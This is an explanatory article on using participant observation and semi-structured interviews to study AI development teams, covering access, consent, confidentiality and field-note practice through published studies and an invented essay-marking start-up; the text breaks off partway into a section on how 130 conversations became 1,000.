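# Participant observation and semi-structured interviews in the study of AI development teams

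## What are participant observation and semi-structured interviews, and why use them on AI teams?

Participant observation and semi-structured interviewing are two methods for studying how people live and work. In participant observation, a researcher spends extended time in a group, shares some of its activity and records what happens. A study built mainly on this method is called an ethnography, as is the written account of it. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares an interview guide of topics, questions and follow-up prompts, but may reorder them, skip some and add new ones during the conversation. Anthropologists and sociologists have used both methods in villages, factories, hospitals and scientific laboratories. Since the 1980s, a fairly small number of them have also used these methods to study the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

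A reader can usually learn a good deal about a finished AI system from documents such as a research paper, code, or a table of test scores. It is much harder to learn from them why the team picked that data, or who objected to the choice and then gave up. Social scientists watch teams at work and ask them questions to find that out.

### Who builds an AI system, and in what order

An AI team may have three people in a start-up or several hundred in a large company. Research scientists propose methods, and engineers write the software and run the computing jobs. Annotators, often contractors in another country, label examples. Product managers decide what the system is for and when it ships. Many teams also bring in domain experts, such as teachers, doctors or recruiters, who know the field where people will use the system. Large companies also employ staff to test for dangerous or unfair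 behaviour. In a university laboratory, one doctoral student may do nearly all of this work.

The team first defines the problem by turning a loose goal, such as "help teachers with marking", into a task that a computer can perform and the team can score. It then gathers examples and, for many tasks, pays people to attach an accepted answer to each one. The team trains or tests its model against the resulting set, called the ground truth. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Developers of large language models do this in stages, first on huge amounts of text and then on narrower material that teaches the model to follow instructions. To evaluate the model, the team runs it on examples held back from training and computes metrics, which are numbers that summarise performance, such as the share of answers that match the ground truth.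 A benchmark is a test with a fixed metric that many groups use to compare their systems. At release, the team hands the system to users and watches for problems.

Real projects seldom run in that order. After a poor score, people go back to the data or the problem definition, and a fieldworker often learns more from those returns than from the steps themselves.

### An invented episode: a team drops a test metric

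In an invented example, a start-up is building a system that marks school essays. Each Monday the team looks at a table of three metrics: overall agreement with teachers' marks, the average size of the error, and agreement on essays by pupils writing in a second language. The test set has only 40 second-language essays, so each one moves that figure by 2.5 percentage points. After one round of retraining, agreement on them falls from 80 to 70 per cent, a difference of four essays. The team has a customer demonstration in nine days. By the following Monday, the table no longer includes this metric, and the technical report the company later publishes gives only the other two.

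A participant observer has been with the team for four months and helped label some of those 40 essays. Her notes record that the product manager brought up the demonstration before anyone mentioned the sample size. An engineer proposed collecting 200 more essays, and a colleague worked out that this would take three weeks. The former teacher on the team began to object but stopped when the conversation moved on. Nobody said "let's drop it", but the engineer deleted the column on Thursday afternoon. An interview could easily miss this, because someone asked later who decided to drop the metric would probably give a name, although there was no moment of decision.

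An interviewer arrives six weeks later. The engineer tells her that the number was mostly noise and that he once saw a project lose a month chasing a number like it. The teacher says she took the removal to be temporary. The observer heard neither account in the meeting, since colleagues rarely explain to each other what they take for granted. The interviewer can also put the same questions to people at fifteen other companies, which someone who spends a year in one office cannot do. Neither researcher can tell whether the system marks second-language pupils unfairly, since the team would need more essays to find that out.

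*How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020) divides the work between methods in much the same way, using the example of a hospital that wants to know why an emergency treatment is running late. Researchers first read the written procedures to learn how care should go, then observe how it actually goes. They use interviews to find out why the two differ. The doctors may never have seen the procedures, may disagree with them, or may lack the equipment to follow them. Interviews also cover situations that nobody can practically or ethically watch, though hearing someone describe what they did is different from seeing it, and researchers have long disputed how much that difference matters.

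### What sets the two methods apart from their neighbours

Busetto and colleagues distinguish the participant observer, who is part of the setting, from the non-participant, who is in the room but tries not to influence what happens there. Their example of a participant is a nurse working in the intensive care unit under study. In the classic definition, from Becker's *Problems of Inference and Proof in Participant Observation* (1958), the observer joins in a group's daily life, watches how its members behave in the situations they ordinarily meet, and talks with them to find out how they interpret what happened. Becker and his colleagues followed medical students through lectures and dissections, ate with them, took night call with them and sat around in their fraternity houses. They stayed with one small group at a time for a week to two months, and their files came to about five thousand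 single-spaced pages.

Taking part in the work helps an observer understand it but makes her somewhat less detached. The observer who labelled essays for the start-up knows how thin the sample is, which a silent visitor might not. But labelling also made her partly responsible for the number under discussion and left her less time to take notes.

Becker also distinguishes remarks that people volunteer from answers to questions. If the former teacher mentions over lunch, unasked, that the second-language column is gone, that is better evidence of her concern than a "yes" to "did it worry you that the column went?", because she may not have worried about it until she was asked. An observer hears both kinds of remark, but an interviewer hears far fewer volunteered ones, which is one reason for interviewers to ask open questions.

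A semi-structured interview falls between a questionnaire and an open conversation. In a questionnaire, the researcher fixes the wording, and often the possible answers, in advance. If asked how often his team changes its metrics, the engineer could truthfully tick "sometimes", and the researcher would never hear of the 40 essays. As Busetto and colleagues put it, a written survey by its nature measures only what the researcher already knows or expects to be relevant. In an open conversation, the engineer might bring up the essays himself or might spend an hour on the investors, and after thirty such talks the researcher would have little to compare. A semi-structured interview uses a guide, which might contain the line "tell me about the last metric your team stopped using" and a prompt about who was involved. When the engineer mentions the lost month on an earlier project, the interviewer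 sets aside the next question and asks about that.

### From the Trobriand Islands to the laboratory

Participant observation began in anthropology. Frank Hamilton Cushing lived among the Zuni of the American Southwest in the late nineteenth century, and Bronisław Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands during the First World War, generally gets credit for making long residence a serious research method. Most accounts trace the term to *Social discovery* (1924), by the American adult educator Eduard Lindeman.

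Lindeman used the term "participant observer" in an odd sense. In *Dynamic Social Research*, Hader and Lindeman (1933) studied committees in which workers and managers of American companies met, and their "participant observers" were two managers who already attended the meetings. The researchers drew up questions from verbatim minutes, then interviewed the managers and other participants. In one case the workers asked for four extra holidays. The chairman, a manager, argued against the request at length and then asked whether any points remained. From the minutes, the researchers thought he wanted to hear every argument. The interview revealed that management had decided to refuse before the meeting began, and that he was only asking the group to agree with his statement of its position. A researcher today would call those two managers informants. Lindeman's use of the term has lasted less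 well than the principle behind the procedure, which is that interpreting an event requires an insider's view as well as an outsider's.

In the 1970s a few scholars began doing fieldwork among scientists. *Forty Years after Laboratory Life* (Havstad, 2020) collects the dates of the first of these laboratory studies, which began within two years of each other. Michael Lynch worked in a neuroscience laboratory in 1975 and 1976. Bruno Latour was at the Salk Institute in California, among researchers studying hormones and the brain, from October 1975 to August 1977. Karin Knorr Cetina spent the year from October 1976 at a government-funded research centre in Berkeley. Sharon Traweek's book on particle physicists followed in 1988.

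In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and Woolgar wrote up the Salk fieldwork, aiming to study scientists as an anthropologist would study an unfamiliar tribe. Latour knew next to no science when he arrived, and they saw this as an advantage because they thought an observer who adopted the scientists' own concepts would stop noticing things. This part of their method fits AI teams least well. An observer who did not know how uncertain a percentage from a sample of 40 is could not tell whether the engineer's reason was good or just convenient.

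Findings from one laboratory may also not apply to others. Havstad complains that scholars routinely generalise from such studies without justifying it, and tested whether the findings would hold by repeating the Salk Institute study in another laboratory there more than three decades later. The results matched to "a remarkable degree". But both laboratories studied hormones at the same institute, so the match gives little reason to generalise to a software company.

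Computer scientists got less of this attention than biologists did, although the anthropologist Diana Forsythe was already doing fieldwork among AI researchers in the 1980s. In *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2020), the sociologist Florian Jaton still found very little published on how computer scientists work. From November 2013 to March 2016, he was a full member of a Swiss university laboratory for digital image processing. He took part in its projects, and unlike Latour he thought it necessary to become fairly competent in its subject.

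### What papers and manuals leave out

Computer scientists publish a lot, but their papers may not show how the work was done, which is a reason to observe and interview them. Latour and Woolgar took up the biologist Peter Medawar's 1964 complaint that printed papers systematically misrepresent the work that leads to them. Their own notes include an example of what papers omit. A scientist shouts from his office to ask whether any clinical group has reported a certain substance in tumour cells. A colleague shouts back that a conference abstract presented this as well known. Pressed for the evidence, he admits he is not sure that anyone tested for it directly, and the first man suggests trying it in Monday's assay. A paper on the subject would include the result of the assay but not the doubt that prompted it.

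Jaton applies the argument to algorithms, drawing on Lynch's 1985 book about his neuroscience fieldwork. For Lynch, the methods section of a paper offers "step-by-step maxims of conduct for the already competent practitioner", who fills the gaps from unwritten experience. Someone who studies science only through its papers misses that experience. Jaton adds that authors have to defend their algorithm against rival algorithms, so they leave out their hesitations and arrange the text to leave the reader no alternative.

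Manuals have a different defect, according to Jaton, who draws on a 1995 article by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They describe how people should work, which their writers can do only through "the deletion of contingencies and differences". Suchman (1983) had made a related point about the auditing of bills in an accounts office. Part of the staff's job is to work out what a procedure means in each case. Students learn from machine-learning textbooks to choose their metrics before they look at the results. A reader who took that as a description of practice would wrongly conclude that the start-up's third column could not have disappeared.

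The argument is strong for biology in the 1970s. It is weaker for AI, because software teams leave traces that work at a laboratory bench does not. They keep a history of every change to the code, logs of experiments, and years of chat messages. Someone with access to these records could date the deletion of the column to the minute, but would find the reason for it only if somebody had typed it. Outsiders mostly see just the published report.

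Jaton also concedes that the objection applies to sociologists. Nobody can write down an event in full, so an ethnographer chooses what to keep, just as the author of a paper does. Fieldwork offers a different selection, made by somebody with no algorithm to defend. He thinks this selection has become worth having because people now argue over what algorithms do. Similarly, nobody needs to see how a trapeze act is prepared while it goes well, but after an accident the parties to the dispute will want to know, and they have little to negotiate about without an account of the preparations.

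### What papers, code and benchmarks show better

Researchers still need the documents. Jaton objects to relying on them alone, but regards manuals as crucial because, before analysing algorithms, a sociologist needs to learn their basic components.

A paper is a far better source than field notes for the exact details of a method. An observer who tries to reconstruct a formula from a whiteboard discussion will probably get it wrong, whereas the paper contains the formula, usually along with the size of the data set and the settings used. Researchers can also read and run the code. The people at the start-up may all speak of "agreement with teachers" while the program counts any mark within one grade as a match. If the programmer who wrote that line has left, interviews won't reveal the rule, but it can be found by reading the file for ten minutes.

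Benchmarks allow comparison on a far larger scale than fieldwork can, since anyone with access can put hundreds of systems through the same test and repeat it next year. Fieldwork is also poorly suited to questions of frequency, which Busetto and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition of qualitative research. To find out how many companies have quietly stopped reporting a metric between one model and the next, a researcher would do better to compare their published reports than to spend a year in one of their offices.

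## How does a researcher get inside an AI team, and on what terms?

The observer at the essay-marking start-up saw the third column disappear because several people had each given her permission for something different. Researchers call this access, meaning the permission and the practical ability to be present, ask questions, see documents and publish. A founder may agree over lunch that she can sit in on Monday meetings, but an engineer has to create an account for her before she can look at the table of metrics afterwards. Only two people can open the folder with the draft technical report. The company's lawyer will want a say in whether she may write that the column vanished. Any of these people can change their minds, and she may have to ask for everything again if the company hires a new head of research or starts raising money.

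A researcher needs more than access to the building. The computer science faculty where Jaton did his fieldwork was open from seven in the morning to seven in the evening, and tourists came in to photograph the architecture. But most projects required connecting to the servers and running advanced software, which nobody could do without an e-mail address and an account in the administrative system. Jaton had both from the start but still had to keep asking for things. Nearly two years into his stay, he used a weekly meeting to ask his colleagues to help him document how they programmed.

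### Gold's four roles

Sociologists often describe a fieldworker's position using four roles that Raymond Gold set out in *Roles in Sociological Field Observations* (1958). The roles range from the complete observer, who has no dealings with the people under study, to the complete participant, who works among them without telling them about the research.

| Role | In an AI team | What the researcher learns | What it costs |
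|---|---|---|---|
| Complete observer | Watches recorded meetings or a public software project and never speaks to the team | How people behave when the researcher has no influence on them | Cannot ask what anything means, and easily misreads it |
| Observer-as-participant | Visits for a day, or interviews each person once | How accounts differ across many people or companies | Has too little contact to notice and correct a misunderstanding |
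| Participant-as-observer | Joins the team for months, and everyone knows why | How decisions develop, and what people say unprompted | Finds it harder to stay detached from friends and shared work |
| Complete participant | Takes a job on the team and keeps the research secret | What people would hide from a researcher | Deceives colleagues, and can ask only what the job gives a reason to ask |

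Gold warned that a complete participant may adopt the group's outlook so thoroughly that she stops being a researcher, and that a complete observer, who never talks to the people she studies, may dismiss their views without having understood them. He classed the one-visit interview as observer-as-participant, so most interview studies of developers belong in that category.

Secret fieldwork is poorly suited to AI teams, even apart from the ethics. The laboratories around Jaton had about twenty members each, and he points out that nobody could have blended in to study one secretly.

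Gold's scale also combines how much of the work the researcher does with how much the team knows about the research, and in a company these can vary independently. An employee can do a full-time engineering job and tell everyone that she is also studying them. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the first author spent twelve weeks as a recognised member of a team that was developing a system based on a large language model. The study put a researcher on the team because teams negotiate what experts contribute under limits of resources and organisation, and because the standards for judging such a system change during the work, so someone who came in afterwards would find only the final standards.

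### How a sociologist joined an image-processing laboratory

Jaton had no formal training in computer science, and the professors he first approached were not interested. They found his questions too abstract and the likely impact too uncertain. Early in 2013, for reasons unrelated to him, the institute's management began to invest in a centre for digital humanities. This brought its computer scientists into contact with the human sciences faculty of a neighbouring university, where Jaton was based. Through those contacts he met the director of the laboratory he would join. After a few brief exchanges, she agreed to support his application for a national fellowship that promoted interdisciplinary research. He won it in September 2013, after several selection rounds, and it committed him to a four-year doctoral project shared between the two faculties.

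The fellowship gave him an official place in both institutions. It also came with money from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which presumably made it easier for a laboratory director to accept a sociologist.

From that November he had the same rights and duties as any other member. He had a desk and could use the computing infrastructure. In return, he attended the weekly meetings, presented his work at least once a semester, and joined an image-processing project the director assigned him to. He found the first days very hard, and spent a good part of his time in classes on signal processing and programming so that he could talk to his colleagues about their work. The compulsory presentations were useful because he had to put his early ideas to the people they were about, and often had to revise them.

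Access like Jaton's would be hard to plan for, because he arrived at the one moment when the institute wanted links with people like him. A university laboratory also has more reason than a company to take in a stranger, since it exists partly to train newcomers and publishes most of its work. Most research funding in Jaton's host faculty was public.

### Researchers already on the payroll

Employees are often best placed to do fieldwork in companies, because few companies would let an outsider sit with one project for twenty months. Wolf and Paine (2020), in *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering*, draw on a study that began in autumn 2017 at a large technology company they call TechCorp. Wolf worked at IBM Research at the time, and Paine at a national laboratory. Their paper covers four projects. The fieldwork on the biggest, a system to support people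 who design computing infrastructure, ran for twenty months, from December 2017 to August 2019, and had 72 informants. Another project, a tool for data scientists who want to improve their models, had only eight informants but lasted almost a year.

The fieldwork also contributed to the products. On the biggest project, it included designing and running a programme through which users gave feedback to the technical team. Such work gives a company a good reason to keep a researcher around, and it also means that the study shaped some of the exchanges between users and developers.

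*Who and What Drives Algorithm Development* (Sappington and a collaborator, 2018) describes a case with much more participation. In 2014 and 2015 Rodney Sappington was a senior data scientist at a Silicon Valley start-up developing algorithms to detect disease in medical images, beginning with lung nodules. He helped lead the work and discussed whom to hire with the lead scientist on walks around the neighbourhood.

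Sappington describes a meeting with a large health insurer, whose executives offered the start-up data on billions of transactions. They wanted a model that would rank medical practices by how likely they were to commit fraud, and said the aim was to spare honest doctors unnecessary audits. Sappington asked whether the insurer couldn't use the same model to find more practices to audit. An executive answered that this would be bad for business, and added that the company never audited a practice twice in one year. Sappington replied that he had worked in a surgical practice that this insurer had audited twice in one year. By then the start-up's chief executive had already shifted in his chair, because the start-up needed the data.

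An outside ethnographer would probably not have been in the negotiation, and would have had no way of knowing that the executive's claim was wrong. But Sappington was a party to it and had a grievance against the other side. The published account is his, and the insurer's team might remember it differently.

Sappington was both an anthropologist and a data scientist, and it is hard to imagine the start-up making room for him if he had only been an anthropologist. According to Sappington, people there considered social scientists "not useful". They kept even radiologists, the intended users, at a distance as consultants and advisers.

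An employee-researcher therefore gets the access that Jaton needed a fellowship and some luck to obtain, and gets it in places that would have turned him away. But one organisation then controls her salary, her access and often her right to publish, and if she loses the job, her fieldwork ends the same day.

### Studying up

Anthropologists call research on people with more power or status than the researcher "studying up". The term goes back to Laura Nader's essay *Up the Anthropologist* (1972), which urged anthropologists to study the powerful as closely as they had studied the poor. Nader expected the objection that the powerful are busy, scattered and unwilling to be studied. She answered that anthropologists had dealt with difficult access before, and that they should use documents and interviews where they could not live among the people they were studying.

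Nader wanted elites studied in relation to other people. Souleles, in *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, describes the aim as combining studying up with studying down to record a "wider social circuit". For an AI system, that circuit would include the annotator who labels examples for a contractor and the executive who sets the labelling budget. Annotators are usually easier to reach than executives, though they may be just as afraid of losing their jobs.

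Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork among American nuclear weapons scientists, went further, suggesting in 1997 that anthropologists who study powerful groups may have "to abandon, or at least subordinate" participant observation, the technique that defined their discipline (quoted in *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*, 1998). He proposed "polymorphous engagement", in which the researcher meets people at several sites, sometimes online, and collects material from many kinds of sources. The peacekeeping paper accepts that many questions about powerful elites and complex multinational organisations require something like this.

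### Working from outside

In *Algorithms as culture* (2017), Nick Seaver, an anthropologist who studied the makers of music recommendation systems, argues that a researcher can learn a great deal about software companies without getting past the barriers that keep researchers out. Among the companies' reasons for these barriers, inkdroid (2018), a blog that discusses the article, mentions competition, the risk that people will game the service once they know how it works, and the fear of bad press.

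Seaver calls his main tactic scavenging, and Carrigan quotes his description of it in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*. Seaver chatted off the record with engineers about industry gossip, and compared what they told him with press releases and the engineers' own social media posts. He found arguments and technical plans on mailing lists, in patent applications and at hackathons, events where programmers build something together in a day or two. He also treated obstacles to access as evidence. If an interview takes six weeks to arrange and a press officer insists on sitting in, the researcher has learned something about how the company controls information.

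Seaver adds two warnings about reading such material. Outsiders tend to speak of a company as if it were one person, but the founder, an engineering team and the intern who runs the social media account may hold different views. Engineers are also often ironic, and a critic who takes their jokes seriously will conclude that they have simple-minded beliefs about technology.

He argues, in part, that there is no single hidden thing to get access to. Even inside one company, people use the word "algorithm" for different parts of a system, so a researcher with full access would not find one thing that is the algorithm. He seems right that full access would not settle everything, but that doesn't show that partial access is enough for any given question.

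In Seaver's best-known example, from *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (2018), an engineer called Brad explains how he decides whether his playlist algorithm is working. He listens to it, and if he likes the result, a teammate listens, then the rest of the team and the product manager, then the whole company and some small groups of users. A patent application would not reveal this. Seaver knew to ask about it, and knew where Brad's table stood, because the company had given him some access.

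At the invented start-up, a scavenger could compare two public reports and notice that a metric was missing from the later one. She might meet the engineer at a conference and hear him complain about small samples. But she could not find out that someone had brought up the customer demonstration before anyone mentioned the sample. Seaver's claim holds up well for what people in an industry believe and argue about, but badly for the order in which a particular team did things.

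*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) uses only public texts to examine how OpenAI used words such as "ethics" and "safety" between December 2015 and July 2025. It combines term counts across the archive of the company's public communications with a close reading of some of the texts. A study like this can follow ten years of public language, which no fieldworker could, but it cannot show whether anyone at the company acted differently when the language changed. The method also limits which companies can be studied, since one of the four conditions for selecting a case was a dated, publicly accessible archive.

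Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, is more cautious than Seaver and notes that ethnographers "can only study places and practices to which they have access". She gives four reasons why outsiders cannot see into algorithms. Companies keep them secret, most people cannot read code, machine-learning systems can be unintelligible even to experts, and large systems are too big for anyone to survey. Entry to a company removes only the first obstacle. Someone with Jaton's training could overcome the second, but the other two also affect the people who built the system.

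Her answer is to study what happens around an algorithm, and she offers three strategies:

- **Refraction** means watching what changes when an algorithm meets an existing group. In newsrooms in the United States and France, Christin studied software that shows how many people are reading each article. Some journalists dismissed the numbers as vanity metrics and others welcomed them as democratic feedback, which revealed how each newsroom saw its readers.
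- **Comparison** means studying similar tools in different settings. Christin and a colleague compared predictive software in police departments and criminal courts. Staff in both feared surveillance by managers and replacement. Police officers did not find their tools especially opaque, while legal professionals often found theirs mysterious, and the police, who work in a stricter hierarchy, implemented theirs more strictly.
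- **Triangulation** usually means checking a claim against a different kind of evidence. Christin uses the word more narrowly, for using algorithms to improve the fieldwork itself. A researcher who types her key terms and names into a search or recommendation system may find people and cases that she had overlooked, and may learn how the system places her in relation to them.

The first two strategies also require access, but to newsrooms, police stations and courts instead of software companies. Christin's definition of refraction includes building algorithms, but her worked examples are about people who use them. A researcher who wants to know why a development team chose its data would be using these strategies to ask a different question, though often a worthwhile one. Comparison is the best suited to studying development teams, because a month at each of two small AI companies may show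 more about what is unique to either than two months at one of them.

### Frontier AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Access is hardest at the frontier AI companies, the few firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. No independent researcher appears to have published a study from 2025 or 2026 based on months of participant observation inside one. It is hard to be sure, because fieldwork takes a long time to reach print. Jaton left his laboratory in 2016 and his book came out in 2020, so a sociologist who joined a frontier company in 2025 might well have published nothing yet. A company could also have admitted someone on condition that they keep the work confidential. For now, readers have to rely on other kinds of work, some of which is called ethnography.

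Independent interviews come closest to getting a researcher inside an AI team. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with people who included research scientists at frontier companies and others who had left such companies. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether participants expected AI systems to automate AI research and how companies make deployment decisions. In Gold's terms, this is observer-as-participant work. It records what insiders expect to happen and how they describe their employers, but the interviewers did not observe them at work.

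Journalists get closer to the social life of these companies. In a June 2026 interview, the writer Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi about her "AI ethnographies", in which she talks to a researcher from a frontier company for an hour, off the record. She also goes to the industry's parties and conferences. When she asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea. An academic interviewer bound to a formal protocol might not have got that answer. But other researchers have no transcripts to check, and Sun did her fieldwork in the city around the companies rather than inside them. She is careful about generalising from it, and when she repeats an influential person's remark that humans should perhaps not stay in charge, she says she does not think the view is common inside the companies.

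A short visit yields less than either, because the hosts choose the day and the people the researcher meets, and the team can postpone an awkward meeting until the researcher has left.

The companies also study their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) cites OpenAI's *Research Acceleration: The View Inside OpenAI* and a report from the Anthropic Institute on measuring the pace of development inside frontier companies. Employees who write such reports can consult logs and colleagues that no outsider can reach. However, the company decides what to measure and release, and an outsider cannot go back to the same staff with a different question. The paper also cites a risk report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Such evaluators may get access to a company's systems without sitting in on its meetings.

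Other studies concern the community around the companies. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) analyses how people who want to reduce the dangers of advanced AI recruit newcomers and come to agree on what counts as knowledge. It covers web forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper is not about any one company, but members of this community work throughout the technology industry, so it could help explain why a safety researcher at a frontier company finds a certain argument obvious. It does not cover how her team decides to release a model. A second project, mentioned in the announcement of a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP, is closer to the question of how teams work. It concerns the working practices of people in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

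### Consent when the manager has already said yes

A manager can let a researcher in on the company's behalf, but she cannot consent for the people who report to her. They may find it awkward to refuse someone their boss has invited. The researcher has to ask each of them separately and must not tell the manager who declined.

Individual consent is hard to manage in an AI team. If one of eight people declines to take part, the researcher can still attend the Monday meeting and leave that person's remarks out of her notes, but then the notes may not show why the team changed its mind. New staff join who haven't consented. The team's chat archive also contains messages that people wrote before they knew about the research, and some of those people have since left.

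When the researcher is a colleague, staff have a further reason to worry about refusing. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a workshop with eight employees of a company where the first author was both AI Governance Officer and researcher. The participants knew about this dual role and knew that declining to take part in the research would not affect their employment or performance evaluation. An outside researcher helped to run the workshop and took her own notes, and the second author, who was independent of the company, reviewed the research design. These are good terms for such a study, but the workshop was a company activity in paid working hours, so employees could probably decline to be research subjects more easily than they could decline to attend.

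Interviewers who approach people directly can avoid the manager, but they take on more responsibility for what happens to those people. Gusterson learned this in the mid-1990s, when he went from studying American weapons scientists to studying Russian ones. UBC Anthropology's *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists* summarises a later commentary in which he admits that he had not thought through the risks to his interviewees and himself beforehand. An AI researcher who talks about unreleased work faces smaller dangers, mainly dismissal or a lawsuit, but the interviewer should still consider them before the first call.

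### Secrecy agreements and company review

Companies often ask visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement on arrival, a contract in which they promise not to reveal certain information. A researcher can usually accept a ban on publishing code, customer names or the details of unreleased products. But if the agreement covers everything she learns on the premises, she cannot publish her findings. Even Jaton's university laboratory had an unofficial "nondisclosure arrangement", which everyone else had to respect when members of young companies that had grown out of its research sometimes presented their work at the weekly meetings.

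Many companies also want to read the manuscript before publication. A right to check for trade secrets is very different from a right to approve the conclusions, so the researcher should settle which one applies before the fieldwork starts, when they can still walk away. *Engaged AI Governance* reports that the company reviewed the paper solely for proprietary or commercially sensitive information and did not edit or block any findings, including those about difficulties in putting the governance work into practice. Such a statement is worth looking for in any study of a company, although it cannot show what an employee decided to leave out before the company saw the draft.

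### Pseudonyms that colleagues can see through

Researchers usually promise to change participants' names. This protects participants much better from strangers than from colleagues and managers, who are often the ones who could harm them.

Pseudonyms often do little to conceal the organisation a researcher studied. Jaton calls his host a European technical institute, "ETI", but in his acknowledgements he thanks the laboratory's director by name and gives her institution, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The laboratory had between ten and sixteen people, so anyone there at the time could identify most of those he describes. Wolf and Paine describe TechCorp as a large, global technology and services company with headquarters in North America, without naming it. Wolf's employer is listed on the paper's title page, however, so readers will make guesses about the company's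 identity, rightly or wrongly.

Small details identify individuals more readily than names do. Seaver's Brad sits by the windows with the five other members of the radio team, which is all a co-worker would need to identify him. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* removes much more detail, listing participants by kind of employer and job, such as a research scientist at a frontier AI company. The interviewers obtained consent verbally, which also avoids the need for a signed form with a name on it. But they recorded the calls on Google's video service and transcribed them with either OpenAI's Whisper or a commercial service, Otter.AI. A participant who works for one of these firms or a competitor might reasonably ask where the recording goes.

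Removing detail also removes evidence. Only one person at the essay-marking start-up used to be a teacher, so if the observer writes that "a former teacher began to object", everyone in the office will know who it was, even under a pseudonym. The observer could write "a member of the team" instead, but then readers would not learn that the objection came from the only person who had marked such essays for a living. The observer can show the teacher the passage before publication and ask whether she accepts it, but has to remove it if she does not.

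## What does an embedded researcher record from day to day?

Field notes are the dated written record of what a researcher saw, heard and did, and they guard against hindsight. The observer at the essay-marking start-up can show the former teacher a passage about her interrupted objection only because the observer wrote it down that day. By the end of the week the column was gone. From memory, the observer might have described Monday's meeting as the one where the team dropped the metric, though nobody there had decided to drop it. Writing up a busy meeting can take longer than the meeting did.

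### From jottings to a weekly memo

During the meeting she makes jottings, which are a few words, initials and numbers with the time beside them. Hers might read "10.20 demo first. 40! +200 = 3 wks. T: but those are the children who". They only have to make sense to her, and only until the evening. She takes down exact words only where the wording may matter, because someone who tries to transcribe everything stops watching the room. If her typing makes people careful, she can make the jottings in the corridor afterwards.

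She expands the jottings into full notes the same day, before she has heard other people's versions of the meeting. The notes give the order of events and include what she did herself. They also keep apart what happened, what people said and what she makes of it, as in this invented example:

> **Monday, 10.20. Weekly metrics meeting, six people, one by video.** *Description.* The metrics table is on the wall screen. Agreement on the second-language essays is 70, down from 80 last Monday. The product manager mentions the customer demonstration on Wednesday of next week. After that the engineer says the set has only 40 essays. He suggests collecting 200 more, and a colleague works out that this would take three weeks. The former teacher starts to speak but stops when the product manager asks about the server bill. *Quotation.* The former teacher said, "But those are the children who". The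 engineer said, though not in these exact words, that we could get another 200. *Interpretation.* The demonstration may have made three weeks sound impossible, though nobody said so. I can't tell whether the teacher gave way or just lost her turn. I helped label these essays, so I may be too ready to think the number matters. *For tomorrow.* Does the teacher bring it up again? Who can edit the table?

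This note is still usable when the column disappears on Thursday. If the observer had written "the product manager pressured the team into dropping the metric", she could not have known later whether she had seen pressure or inferred it. The description is also consistent with the engineer's explanation that the number was mostly noise.

She files a dated copy of Monday's table with her notes, since the team will overwrite the original, and records who made it and for whom. She saves the questions at the end for the next day. She may wait until after lunch to ask the one about the teacher, in case the teacher brings it up unasked.

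On Friday the researcher rereads the week's notes and writes an analytical memo, a page or two on what she thinks is going on. If she writes that the team drops uncertain numbers from its tables when a deadline is close, she should also write what would count against this, such as an uncertain number that stayed in a table through a deadline, so that she knows to look for one. She keeps memos separate from notes so that she can see later when an idea first occurred to her and which notes she wrote with it already in mind. She labels the notes systematically at a later stage.

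### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes such a routine in enough detail for others to copy. Between June and August 2025, its first author, Annalisa Szymanski, joined a project manager for user experience, a technical lead and a software engineer at a private American university. The three were building a chatbot to advise university teachers on their teaching, and worked with the university's teaching centre, whose consultants give such advice in person.

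Szymanski observed for 70.8 hours, or just under six hours a week. The team held a half-hour meeting every day and two weekly ones, of 30 and 75 minutes, with the scholar who represented the centre. If the team worked a five-day week and she attended every meeting, these would account for 51 hours, leaving about 20 for workshops with the centre's experts, planning sessions and unscheduled conversations. She was therefore absent for most of the working week, and much of what she knew about the time between meetings must have come from e-mail, shared documents and Slack, the team's chat service, all of which she could access.

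She made jottings in meetings and expanded them the same day under fixed headings: actors, activities, artifacts (documents, prompts and scoring rubrics), decision points, rationales, tensions or trade-offs, and follow-ups. The fixed headings make days comparable and gaps visible. If she has an entry under "decision points" and nothing under "rationales", she knows what to ask the next day. But the headings also steer her attention. An observer with a daily space for decision points will tend to find some, although changes can happen without one, as when the start-up's column disappeared.

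Each week she wrote a memo and reread earlier ones to check whether her interpretations had drifted. She also collected draft rubrics, workshop materials, chatbot outputs with people's comments on them, and summaries of test results. Towards the end she interviewed all three developers, the centre's representative and several experts for 45 to 60 minutes each, using questions drawn from the notes.

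The researcher was a participant-as-observer in Gold's terms. She offered context in meetings when the others invited it and occasionally helped to run sessions with experts, but she took no responsibility for the team's deliverables and tried to stay out of final design decisions. This arrangement was practical, because if she had written the scoring rubric, she would later have been asking colleagues to criticise her own work.

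This boundary is hard to maintain. Szymanski had already done research on involving experts in evaluating language models, and had co-written a paper on the limits of using one model to grade another, a method this team was about to use. Her questions about evaluation could have influenced the team even if she meant them only as questions. The paper also reports that the team's awareness of her role encouraged reflective discussion, so some of the reflection in her notes might not have occurred without her. She used memos and regular debriefs to track such effects, which helped her notice them but could not remove them.

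### How 130 conversations became 1,000

The study's most useful material is its account of a chain of decisions about data. The team wanted what it called "gold standard" conversations between a teacher and an expert to train and test the chatbot. The centre's consultants had such conversations every day, so the team first planned to record them.

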